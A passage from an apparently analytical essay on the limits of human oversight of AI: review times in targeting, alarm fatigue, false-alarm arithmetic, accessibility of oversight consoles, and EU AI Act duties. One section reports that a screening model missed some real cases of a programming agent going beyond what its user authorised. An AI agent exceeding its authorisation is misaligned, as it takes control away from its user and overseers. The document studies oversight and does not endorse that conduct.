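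The human who makes the final decision may spend two hours on it or two seconds. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir representatives that parts of the process can be automated until the human only has to approve the target. In trials, a soldier did so on a phone or tablet. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, though he gave no figure. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target and warns that they have less and less time to do so.

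On the first day, a US strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. It is disputed whether AI contributed. Semafor's sources blame human analysts, who they say failed to notice subtle changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or left it out of the database. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

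If both accounts are right, an officer might not have found the error by looking at the same file for longer. Someone had to compare the file with newer information, as the alerts recommended. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November 2026. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that for months commanders had not ordered the stage of the inquiry in which analysts examine the intelligence behind a strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides.

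### Checking work that would take a person days

AI agents now produce much larger pieces of work than a job applicant's score or an insurance claim. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length, in hours of a skilled person's work, of tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models have reached 27 hours on a set of mostly software tasks.

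An overseer who spends five minutes on such a piece of work gives it 0.3% of the time a person would have needed to produce it. If a proper check takes a tenth of that production time, she needs 2.7 hours for each and can finish two a day. METR finds that the length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. If the time for a check grew in proportion, the number she could finish would halve just as often.

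The overseer's work may not grow in proportion to the agent's, because checking can be far easier than doing. A programmer can run automatic tests on 27 hours' worth of code in minutes, and METR's tasks have answers that can be checked. But if an agent researches 40 candidates and writes a report on whom to hire, no test will show that it misread a reference on page 30. The overseer has to read the sources. She can't assume the report is sound, because models fail half the time on the longest tasks in METR's measure.

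### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

When nobody can check everything, software can flag the cases that most need attention. Hospitals have done this for decades. Bedside monitors track a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and breathing, and sound an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit. Staff who hear many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue.

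For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The monitors generated more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were only messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one from those beds about every four minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

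An alarm can also be accurate and still need no action, for example when a patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers. In a 2015 study of video recordings from a children's hospital, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found that 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses who had recently been exposed to more of these alarms took longer to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so the nurses' workload may explain part of the delay.

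Evidence on deaths comes mainly from incident reports. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. A US Food and Drug Administration database contains 566 reports of alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010. Besides alarm fatigue, these totals include cases where staff had switched alarms off or set them wrongly, or where nobody could hear them. Hospitals also report only some incidents, and a report doesn't prove that a faster response would have saved the patient.

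Drug-safety alerts are more like the recruiter's work, because they appear on a screen and prompt a professional to reconsider a decision. When a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact badly with another, the software warns her, and she can change the prescription or override the alert. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues later examined whether overrides were appropriate. For outpatients, clinicians overrode 53% of alerts, and about half of the overrides the researchers assessed were appropriate. For hospital inpatients, clinicians overrode 73%, and about 60% of those assessed were appropriate.

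Out of every 100 inpatient alerts, then, clinicians rightly dismissed about 44 and wrongly dismissed about 29. In a 2018 intensive-care study, Adrian Wong and colleagues found that the drug harmed or could have harmed the patient about six times as often after a wrong dismissal as after a justified one.

### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm system can detect nearly every error even when most of its alarms are false. Suppose the ranking tool flags doubtful scores for the recruiter, and 100 of 10,000 scores are wrong. If the tool flags 95% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, it raises 1,085 alarms, of which 990 are false.

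- There are 100 wrong scores, and the alarm flags 95 of them.
- There are 9,900 correct scores, and the alarm flags 990 of them.
- The recruiter sees 95 + 990 = 1,085 alarms, of which 95, or about 9%, are real.

That 9% is the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms that signal a real problem. If *p* is the proportion of outputs that are wrong, *s* the proportion of errors flagged and *f* the proportion of correct outputs flagged, then

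positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The value is low because correct scores outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags produces many false alarms.

| Outputs wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Alarms per 10,000 outputs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 10% | 1,085 | 9% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 1,090 | 9% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 194 | 49% |
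| 0.1% | 95% | 10% | 1,009 | 1% |

Catching every error hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises it to 49%. In the last row, the provider improves the ranking tool but not the alarm. The recruiter sees almost as many alarms as before, but only about one in 100 is real.

### When ignoring alarms is sensible

A recruiter who treats every alarm as false will be right 91% of the time. If each check takes five minutes, she spends an average of 57 minutes checking alarms for every real error she finds. If she has interviews to hold and nobody counts the errors she catches, ignoring the alarms is a reasonable way to save time.

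Ignoring the alarms is not reasonable from the applicant's point of view. Checking takes the recruiter's time, but the applicant is the one harmed by a missed error. If the recruiter ignores every alarm, all 100 wrong scores go through, including the 95 that the software correctly flagged. Telling her to be more careful does not change the 57 minutes.

Many people check only some alarms. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, about 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. This policy works poorly if the alarms all look alike. A recruiter who opened a random 9% of her alarms would find about eight of the 100 wrong scores.

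An alarm that is usually false can still be very useful to someone with time to check it. In the earlier example of 600 applicants a day, six scores would be wrong. If the recruiter checked 72 applicants at random, she would come across fewer than one of the six on average. The alarm gives her about 65 flags a day, which include nearly all of the wrong scores, and she can check them in just under five and a half hours.

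That leaves her little room for anything to go wrong. A colleague whose tools slow each check to seven and a half minutes gets through 48 of the 65 flags. Even if the colleague recognises every error she sees, she finds about four of the six wrong scores on an average day, while the faster recruiter finds between five and six. An employer who looked only at the results might think the colleague was the weaker overseer.

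### Alarm limits in industry

Operators at oil refineries and chemical plants had to deal with too many alarms before overseers of AI did. In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

The industry responded with guidance on how many alarms one person can handle. The main documents are EEMUA 191, from a British association of industrial equipment users, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. ISA-18.2 gives these benchmarks for each operator:

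| Measure | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average rate likely to be acceptable | About 6 an hour, or 150 a day |
| Highest manageable average | About 12 an hour, or 300 a day |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% |

ISA-18.2 also defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, so a warning that needs no action should not be an alarm, and the plant should remove or redesign it. The benchmarks are targets for judging an alarm system, not legal limits. The last row is included because an average can hide a dangerous burst of alarms.

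By this measure, the San Francisco nurse with two patients had too many alarms, about 374 a day. The recruiter's 65 flags in six hours come to about 11 an hour, just below the highest manageable rate. Her flags can wait, unlike some refinery alarms, but each takes her five minutes, so she has no more spare time than the operator.

Neither Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act nor California's automated-decision rules say how many decisions or alarms one overseer can handle. Industrial standards show that experts can agree on a figure for a whole sector, even though plants differ. The missing European standard on oversight could set one for a particular use, such as hiring.

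American law already limits the workload of one group of people who look for rare abnormalities, the technicians who screen cervical smears for signs of cancer. Federal laboratory rules allow each technician to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours. At the maximum pace, that is an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Under the rules, 100 is a maximum and not a target, and a supervisor must set a personal limit for each technician based on performance and reassess it at least every six months. The cap also covers computer-assisted screening. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide as well. A similar rule for AI oversight could account for the overseer's tools and pace.

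### Approving an agent's requests

An AI programming agent may interrupt its user to ask permission before each command or file change, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent approve 93% of these requests, and it warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

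The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that the users were careless, because it doesn't show how many of the harmful requests they approved. The Spanish police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén didn't prove carelessness either. But requests that should nearly always be approved have the same weakness as alarms that are nearly always false, because users learn to expect the usual answer before they read the request.

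Anthropic responded by having a second AI model screen the agent's actions, so that the user sees fewer requests. In Anthropic's tests, the screening wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user had authorised. It is unknown whether a person clicking through hundreds of requests would have missed more.

Many users stop approving each action in advance once they know an AI agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead, which may be a better use of their time because they no longer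 have to answer every routine request. However, a harmful command can then run before anyone has read it.

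## Can a disabled person use the tools that oversight depends on?

The recruiter's colleague with the slower tools can still finish some checks each day. But she can't do any if her screen reader can't read the ranking table, so whether she can oversee the system depends on how its designers built the screen. Two documents set out in detail what an accessible screen requires.

### WCAG 2.2 and EN 301 549

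The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, version 2.2 has 13 guidelines, grouped under the principles that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. "Robust" means that different browsers and assistive tools can interpret the content reliably. Each guideline has "success criteria" that a tester can judge as met or not met.

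The criteria have three levels, from A, which covers the most basic barriers, through AA to AAA, the strictest. A page conforms at level AA if it meets all 55 criteria at levels A and AA. The other 31 criteria are at level AAA. The guidelines also apply to the web interfaces of AI systems.

EN 301 549 is the European standard for accessible information technology. It takes its web requirements from WCAG at level AA. According to Antonucci Rezende (2026) in *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out*, it also covers technologies such as ticket machines, mobile apps, other software, digital documents and emergency communication services. The standard also describes users' needs in general terms, such as being able to use a product with limited hearing.

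The newest version, V4.1.1, appeared on 2 September 2026 and replaces WCAG 2.1 with WCAG 2.2 as the basis for web content. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) expects the European Commission to cite it in the EU's Official Journal on 16 December 2026. Until the Commission does so, the version with legal effect is V3.2.1, from 2021. After that, products that meet V4.1.1 will be presumed to comply with the EU's two main accessibility laws. Companies may choose another way to comply, because the standard is voluntary.

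Hidde's *New EN 301 549 adopted* notes that the requirement on user preferences now has separate clauses for web content, documents and software, where previously only software had one. This change could help overseers with low vision, because these preferences include settings such as larger text or stronger contrast, which a person chooses once for the whole computer.

Conformance applies to whole pages and complete processes. The UK's Department for Education gives the example of a web page that contains a report made with Power BI, a program for displaying data. If the report is inaccessible, the page doesn't conform, even if the rest of it is accessible. An oversight screen that combines charts and controls from several suppliers can likewise fail because of one inaccessible part.

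### A console with a 30-second limit

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to score the urgency of emergency calls, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. A dispatcher oversees the system through a web page that shows each caller's risk score as a red or green square, next to a heat map, a grid whose darker cells mark the answers that most influenced the score. When the system is about to move a caller down the queue, a box pops up and a sound plays. The dispatcher has 30 seconds to click "override" before the change takes effect.

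| Part of the console | WCAG criterion and level | Who may be unable to use it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green square | 1.4.1 Use of colour (A) | People with a colour-vision deficiency | Add the score as a number and a word |
| Heat map | 1.1.1 Non-text content (A) | Blind people | Add a table of the answers and their weights |
| Pop-up box | 4.1.3 Status messages (AA), unless the box takes over the keyboard | Blind people | Code the box so that screen readers announce it |
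| Sound | 1.1.1 Non-text content (A) | Deaf people and people with hearing loss | Add visible text and a flashing light or vibration |
| Override button that needs a mouse | 2.1.1 Keyboard (A) | Blind people and people with limited hand control | Make every control work from the keyboard |
| 30-second limit | 2.2.1 Timing adjustable (A), with exceptions | Anyone who needs longer to read or respond | Let users extend the limit, or remove it |
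| Override that takes effect at once | 3.3.4 Error prevention (AA), if it applies | People with a tremor, among others | Add an undo button |

Most of these repairs are cheap if the provider makes them while building the console, but adding them to somebody else's finished product is harder. The notes of W3C's Nordic Accessibility Community Group describe a Finnish retailer that installed an application to make its website accessible. The regulator, Traficom, found problems that the application could not fix and held the retailer responsible.

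### Reading the score and the heat map

Dispatchers who can't tell the red square from the green one can read a printed score such as "82, high", and a screen reader can announce it to dispatchers who are blind.

In 2003 David Atchison and colleagues measured how colour-vision deficiency affects the recognition of traffic signals. Twenty men with normal colour vision and 49 with a deficiency identified simulated red, yellow and green lights while doing another task. Men with the two most severe types of red-green deficiency took 35% and 53% longer to respond to red lights, and their errors followed a similar pattern. Men with normal colour vision responded in about half a second, so the delay would hardly matter to a dispatcher with 30 seconds, but mistaking a red score for a green one would be a serious error.

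Repeating colour-coded information in another form may not remove the whole disadvantage. In 1988, Barry Cole and a colleague found that people with colour-vision deficiency could still have more difficulty taking in information from screens that paired colour with another code. WCAG requires only that colour is not the sole visual means of conveying information, so a console can meet that criterion and still be slower for some dispatchers to use.

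The heat map is a bigger obstacle. In *Understanding Screen-Reader Users' Experiences with Online Data Visualizations* (2021), Ather Sharif and colleagues compared how 36 screen-reader users and 36 other people found information in online charts. The screen-reader users were 61% less accurate and took 211% longer, or about three times as long. The researchers attributed the difference to the charts being inaccessible. At that ratio, a heat map that a sighted dispatcher reads in ten seconds would take a blind colleague 31 seconds, and the override would already have expired.

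Better software narrowed the gap. In 2022 Sharif and colleagues tested VoxLens, a program that lets people ask questions about a chart aloud, hear a summary or listen to the data as changing tones. Among 21 screen-reader users, it raised accuracy by 122% and cut the time taken by 36% compared with ordinary online charts. If the same reduction applied to the heat map, the blind dispatcher would need about 20 seconds. These estimates are rough because the experiments used general online charts and the participants were not experienced dispatchers working with a familiar screen.

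Criterion 1.1.1 requires a text alternative that serves the same purpose as the image. From the label "heat map of risk factors", the dispatcher can't learn that the system gave most weight to the caller's age and almost none to his chest pain. An automatic test can confirm that a label exists, but a person usually has to judge whether it is good enough. A table would be more useful. The software drew the heat map from numbers, so it can also show those numbers as text, sorted from the largest influence to the smallest.

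This solution doesn't work for every explanation. If the heat map lies over an X-ray, a text description can identify the upper part of the left lung as the area the software relied on. But the overseer still has to judge whether the tissue there looks diseased, and a blind overseer can't do that from a table of numbers. A tactile image may help with simple shapes, but fine differences in a scan are much harder to convey by touch.

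Research on blind people's use of AI also shows how far designers have relied on visual explanations. In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Rahaf Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check the output of AI tools that describe images and text. Participants tried the tools on different objects, used touch and other non-visual skills, compared several devices, and sometimes asked a sighted person. These methods can reveal errors, but most would take longer than 30 seconds.

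### Noticing the alert

Most sighted users notice a message that appears at the edge of the screen, but a screen-reader user hears about it only if the page's code signals the change to the screen reader. Criterion 4.1.3 requires this for status messages, which W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.3 Status Messages (Level AA)* defines as messages about the result of an action, a waiting state, the progress of a process or the existence of an error.

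A pop-up box that takes over the keyboard falls outside the criterion because screen readers already announce it. Such a box is hard to miss, but it interrupts a dispatcher who is typing a caller's address. A box that doesn't take over the keyboard is less disruptive, but it must be coded correctly for screen readers to announce it.

The definition of a status message could let some changes go unannounced. In W3C's example, a survey adds new questions after someone reports being unhappy, and the page need not announce them because new questions are not a status message. A designer might argue that a risk score that changes from red to green during a call is also just new content. The service would protect the dispatcher better if it required an announcement whenever a score changes between urgent and non-urgent.

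A disappearing message can also signal a change in status. If the console shows "monitoring active" and removes the words when monitoring fails, a sighted dispatcher may notice the empty space, but a blind dispatcher hears nothing and has no reason to suspect a fault. W3C recommends a replacement message in such cases, such as "system available" when a busy sign disappears.

W3C warns that too many screen reader announcements can make an application "chatty". For a blind dispatcher who has to listen to a caller at the same time, every unnecessary announcement competes with the caller's voice. She could read alerts on a braille display instead, which would keep her hearing free. Testing with sighted staff would probably not reveal the problem, because they can glance at an alert while they listen.

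A dispatcher with hearing loss may send the caller's voice directly to her hearing aids and miss an alert that beeps from a loudspeaker on her desk. The pop-up box shows the same information, but she can see it only while looking at the screen. A vibrating wristband would alert her when she looks away.

In *Hearing acuity of anesthesiologists and alarm detection* (1994), Wallace and colleagues tested the hearing of 188 anaesthesiologists and considered whether they could hear operating-room alarms. Some had hearing loss that could make high-pitched alarms harder to detect, so a hospital can't assume normal hearing even among doctors who rely on alarms every day. The study did not measure how many alarms they missed during operations, where they could also watch the monitors.

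### Pressing the button

Once the dispatcher decides to override, she has to operate the control. Criterion 2.1.1 requires the control to work from a keyboard. This also helps people who don't type, because many assistive devices send the computer the same signals as a keyboard. One example is a switch that a person with paralysis presses with their head.

Version 2.2 adds criteria for people who have difficulty using a mouse or touchscreen. Under criterion 2.5.8, most buttons must be at least 24 by 24 pixels or have enough space around them. Under criterion 2.5.7, a function that normally requires dragging must also have a simpler method. If the dispatcher changes a caller's priority by dragging the name up a list, the console could add "move up" and "move down" buttons. Both criteria are level AA, so they are in the new EN 301 549 but not the 2021 version.

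A large button close to others is also easy to press by accident, particularly for someone with a tremor. Criterion 3.3.4 requires a way to undo, check or confirm certain actions, including financial transactions, legal commitments and changes to data that users control. An override of a risk score may not be covered. Criterion 3.3.6 covers every submission, but it is at level AAA. For the ambulance console, an undo button would be better than a confirmation box, which would use up part of the 30 seconds.

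### When the time limit has to stay

According to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)*, designers can make a time limit accessible by letting users turn it off, lengthen it at least tenfold in advance, or extend it at least ten times. The last option requires a warning and at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar.

Lengthening the dispatcher's limit tenfold would give her five minutes. If the console offered extensions instead, the warning would have to appear within the first ten seconds, when her screen reader might still be reading the original alert. W3C based the tenfold figure partly on clinical experience. In its example, a 15-second limit for responding and pressing a switch becomes 150 seconds, which W3C says would be enough for almost everyone.

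Designers don't have to offer any of these options if one of two exceptions applies. The real-time exception covers a limit that is a required part of a real-time event, such as an auction, if no alternative is possible. The essential exception covers a limit that users could not extend without invalidating the activity. (Limits longer than 20 hours are also exempt.)

W3C's example of an essential time limit is a website that holds theatre or concert seats for two minutes while a buyer confirms the purchase. If buyers could hold seats for longer, others might lose the chance to buy them. But W3C also describes a ticket site that warns buyers before the two minutes end and lets them extend the limit. Whether a limit is essential therefore depends partly on how the organisation chooses to run the activity.

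The ambulance service could argue that both exceptions cover its 30 seconds, since a real person is waiting and delay could be fatal. The emergency is a real-time event, but the limit exists because the software moves a caller down the queue unless somebody objects. If the caller kept the higher priority until a dispatcher agreed to lower it, the console would not need the limit. Ambulances might then go to people who don't need them while others wait, so a service with very few ambulances might reasonably conclude that it has no alternative.

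In other cases it is clear whether the time limit can be changed. The software in Uber's test car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and no setting could have given the operator more time after that. But if hiring software sends invitations at six o'clock unless a recruiter stops it, the employer can choose a later time.

When an exception does apply, the console meets the criterion even if a disabled dispatcher can't respond in time. Requiring the strictest level wouldn't solve this, because W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.3 No Timing (Level AAA)* also exempts real-time events. The exceptions are reasonable for websites, since W3C can't require an auction to wait. But they make a certificate of conformance least reliable as evidence for the tasks where an overseer has to act fastest.

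The service can still make the task easier. W3C recommends moving as much work as possible out of the time-critical stage. The console could show the weights in text during the call and let the dispatcher record her own view of the call's urgency. She would then have only one decision to make in the last 30 seconds. W3C also notes that a third party can control a time limit, as when an examiner gives a student double time. A supervisor could likewise give a dispatcher more time if the medical risk allowed it.

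### What conformance does not guarantee

Some disabled people would be unable to use a tool even if it passed every WCAG test. AccessibleEU, the European Commission's accessibility centre, states in *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2023) that the guidelines can't address every type, degree and combination of disability. For example, a deafblind dispatcher can't use sound or the visible text that replaces it, and needs braille or vibration.

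The 2021 draft of W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* acknowledges that people with cognitive disabilities are especially likely to face barriers even when content meets level AAA. A dispatcher with dyslexia may need longer to read the alert, and one with ADHD may lose her place each time a box appears. WCAG has criteria on simpler wording and on postponing interruptions, but both are at level AAA, which EN 301 549 doesn't require. The criterion on interruptions also makes an exception for emergencies.

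Accessibility is also difficult to test. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* discusses how hard it is to apply W3C's conformance model to large and constantly changing websites, but maintains that failures are likely to create real barriers. The ambulance console produces a new heat map for every call. A tester can examine a sample, but the provider needs software that generates a correct text version each time.

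The criteria also cover the page, not the dispatcher's performance. They can establish that she is able to read the score and press the button, but not how many of the system's errors she catches or how tired she is after eight hours of listening to synthetic speech. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) treats accessibility and plain language as preconditions for a diverse group of reviewers to oversee AI. It proposes a system that writes medication instructions for patients, including people with low vision or cognitive disabilities, and sends doubtful instructions to human reviewers, but it reports no study with users.

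None of the experiments on charts, colours and alarms described here measured how many errors disabled people caught when overseeing an AI system. The studies identify barriers that would hinder an overseer, but they don't show how well disabled overseers perform with accessible tools. An employer therefore can't use these studies as evidence that a blind or deaf person would be a poor overseer.

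### The Veterans Affairs audit

Large organisations often buy inaccessible systems even when the law forbids it. Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to employees and the public. In July 2025 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published an audit of the department's purchases, *VA Needs to Prioritize Accessibility for Individuals with Disabilities*. It examined 30 systems that the department's technology leaders had ranked among the most important to keep running, and 26 did not comply with Section 508.

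The auditors relied on classifications by the VA's own accessibility office and did not test the systems themselves, so any mistakes in those classifications would carry over into the audit. The headline figure also doesn't separate systems with one minor fault from systems that nobody can open without a mouse, so disabled employees may have been able to use more than four of the systems. The audit was not about AI, but an AI tool bought through the same process would face the same weak checks.

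The audit gives one example that directly affected staff. The department used Adobe Learning Manager to train employees who process benefit claims. The program had a critical defect that kept screen readers from identifying its headline text. A blind employee could therefore have trouble with the training before she reached the system she was supposed to use. If an employer uses such a program to train the people who oversee its AI, they may not gain the competence that Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires.

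The auditors traced the problem to purchasing. Officials put accessibility requirements in the contracts and some vendors declared that their products complied, but nobody at the department checked before buying. Of 29 contracting officers, 19 had received no formal training on Section 508 before the purchases, nor had 22 of the 32 other officials responsible. A senior technology official told the auditors that the department did not prioritise compliance. The department accepted all four of the auditors' recommendations, which concerned training, clearer responsibilities and checks before purchase. Blind federal employees have also sued over inaccessible software.

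### Using one AI to check another

When a tool is inaccessible, some workers turn to AI for help. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026) reports a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind of 1,374 workers, 57% of them disabled. Among the disabled workers, 32% used AI at work to describe images and 25% used it to caption speech, compared with 13% and 14% of workers without disabilities. The sample was unusually well educated, so the shares may differ in the wider workforce.

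If the heat map has no text version, a blind dispatcher can send a picture of it to a chatbot and ask for a description. She then depends on one AI system to check another, and may be unable to tell which one is wrong. One blind job applicant in the survey had to answer questions about images in an automated test. The applicant used ChatGPT to describe them, but the descriptions kept changing. The changes at least showed that something was wrong, which would have been harder to notice if the chatbot had repeated the same mistake.

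People may also explain away a mistaken description. In 2017 Haley MacLeod and colleagues studied how blind and visually impaired people responded to computer-generated captions for pictures on social media. Participants in a small first study trusted the captions a great deal, and when a caption didn't fit the rest of a post, they tended to imagine details that reconciled the two. In a second experiment, with 100 people, participants were more likely to blame the caption for the mismatch when its wording emphasised the chance of error. This suggests that a description tool should show clearly how uncertain its descriptions are, though a dispatcher under time pressure may have little chance to act on the warning.

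The dispatcher's check is no longer independent if the chatbot tends to make mistakes on the same calls as the urgency system. Suppose the urgency system scores 50 of 1,000 calls wrongly, and the chatbot misdescribes 100 of the 1,000 heat maps. If the mistakes are unrelated, the chatbot will misdescribe about five of the heat maps for those 50 calls, and the dispatcher will have accurate descriptions of the other 45. But if both systems tend to fail on the same calls, the chatbot might misdescribe 40 of the 50, leaving her with only ten accurate descriptions. The chatbot is right 90% of the time in both situations, so its overall accuracy doesn't show whether her check is independent.

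The overlap is likely to be larger if both tools use the same underlying model, or if the chatbot can see the first system's score and adjusts its description to fit. The dispatcher's check is also less independent if she asks the chatbot for a conclusion. She can ask which cells are darkest and still make the judgement she is there to make, but if she asks whether the caller needs an ambulance, she merely passes on the chatbot's opinion.

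The check remains useful if the dispatcher has evidence that comes from neither system. She can hear the caller struggling to breathe and override a low score, however the chatbot describes the heat map. A blind recruiter can read an applicant's CV with her screen reader and use an AI description only for a decorative chart in the ranking tool. But someone who can't see X-rays has no comparable evidence when she checks an AI system's reading of them, and a second AI's description would not make her check independent.

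Sighted overseers rely on software summaries too. The heat map simplifies a calculation that nobody in the control room can see, and it can mislead sighted and blind dispatchers alike. A sighted person who reads a chatbot's summary of a 200-page file is in much the same position as a blind person who listens to a description of a chart. But the sighted person can open the file and check a passage, while the blind person can't look at the chart.

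The provider can remove that difference by supplying the heat map's numbers as text. A screen reader would read out that text rather than interpret the picture as a chatbot does, so the blind dispatcher would receive the same information as her sighted colleague without a second AI system in between.

Without that text, the dispatcher may not be allowed to use the chatbot either. Some workers told Shock and Silverman that privacy rules prevented them from entering personal information into AI tools. One worker, who designs systems for people who use assistive technology, wanted image descriptions to check how a screen displays errors. But the test required real contact details, which workplace rules barred the worker from uploading. An ambulance service would have even stronger reasons to keep callers' medical details out of an outside chatbot.

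## Does the law require the overseer's tools to be accessible?

Whether the provider must supply the heat map's numbers as text depends mainly on Article 16(l) of the AI Act. The article requires providers to make sure their high-risk systems meet accessibility requirements "in accordance with" two EU directives, the Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 and the European Accessibility Act of 2019. Commentators disagree about how many systems this covers, and one interpretation would exclude most of the screens that overseers use.

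Recital 80 of the EU AI Act refers to the EU's obligations under the UN disability convention and calls for universal design, which means designing things from the start so that as many people as possible can use them. Its aim is "full and equal access for everyone potentially affected by or using AI technologies", which includes the overseer because she uses the system. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and courts use recitals only to interpret a law's articles.

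### What the two directives cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), the European Accessibility Act, applies to a fixed list of products and services. The products include consumer computers and their operating systems, payment terminals, cash machines, ticket machines and e-readers. The services include telephone services, consumer banking, e-books, online shopping and parts of passenger transport. A consumer is someone who acts for purposes outside their trade or profession. The list does not include the ranking software the recruiter uses, though it may well include the laptop she runs it on.

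Where the directive does cover a service, it protects the customer's side. A bank must make its online loan application accessible to applicants, but this requirement does not extend to the screen an employee uses to check their credit scores, because no consumer sees it. The directive also covers the answering of calls to 112, the European emergency number. An ambulance service must be able to answer a deaf caller who sends text, but the rule does not address whether a deaf dispatcher can use the console.

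The Web Accessibility Directive covers public bodies' websites and the mobile apps they provide for the general public. It also covers staff intranets published or substantially revised on or after 23 September 2019. A job centre's web-based profiling tool could therefore fall under the directive, but an app that a police force gives only to its officers would not. The directive does not cover private employers such as the retail chain.

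### The broad and narrow readings

On the broad reading, Article 16(l) takes the directives' technical requirements and applies them to every high-risk system. On the narrow reading, it applies only to high-risk systems that the directives already cover. The difference matters a great deal for overseers:

| Oversight screen | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's ranking tool at a private retail chain | No accessibility duty | Accessibility duty |
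| Bank employee's screen for checking credit scores | Probably no duty | Accessibility duty |
| Web console on a public ambulance service's recent intranet | Probably a duty | Accessibility duty |

Noori (2025) takes the broad reading in a guide for the European Disability Forum, an umbrella group of disability organisations. He writes that high-risk systems must be accessible to everyone and that developers can show this by following standards such as EN 301 549. The law firm Hogan Lovells takes the narrow reading in its *EU AI Act* commentary, saying that the requirements apply where a high-risk system falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. Its examples are mostly consumer products and services, such as self-service terminals and travel booking.

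The wording of the AI Act gives the broad reading some support. Article 16(l) applies the duty to "the high-risk AI system" without adding "where those directives apply". Article 50(5), on telling people that they are dealing with AI, refers to "the applicable accessibility requirements". The legislature could therefore have limited the duty in Article 16(l) to requirements that already apply, but did not.

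Under the narrow reading, a system complies "in accordance with" a directive by doing what the directive requires of it. The Accessibility Act, an EU directive, requires nothing of products that are not on its list. Under Recital 90, the Act's requirements "are not binding" for such products. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the recital describes only the effect of the Act itself. A later law can make the same requirements binding, and the recital recommends using them to meet duties in other EU laws.

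Under the broad reading, the provider would also have to decide whether to follow the Accessibility Act's requirements for products or those for services, because a ranking tool that the chain uses over the internet could be either. The technical standard reduces this difficulty because it has specific clauses for software and web content.

One objection to the narrow reading is that Article 16(l) would add little, since the directives already bind the products on their lists. But it would still extend the duty to the company that sells the software, whereas the Web Accessibility Directive places it on the public body. A breach could also lead to a fine under the AI Act of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

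On balance, the broad reading fits the text and the recital better, but a provider could reasonably argue for the narrow one. No court can settle the question soon, because the duty does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines will help companies comply with the duties.

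Even on the broad reading, a provider could argue that "in accordance with" also brings the Accessibility Act's exceptions into the AI Act. These excuse companies from requirements that would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the product. But a company that claims an exception must document its assessment and still apply every requirement it can reasonably meet, and "lack of priority, time or knowledge" is not a legitimate reason.

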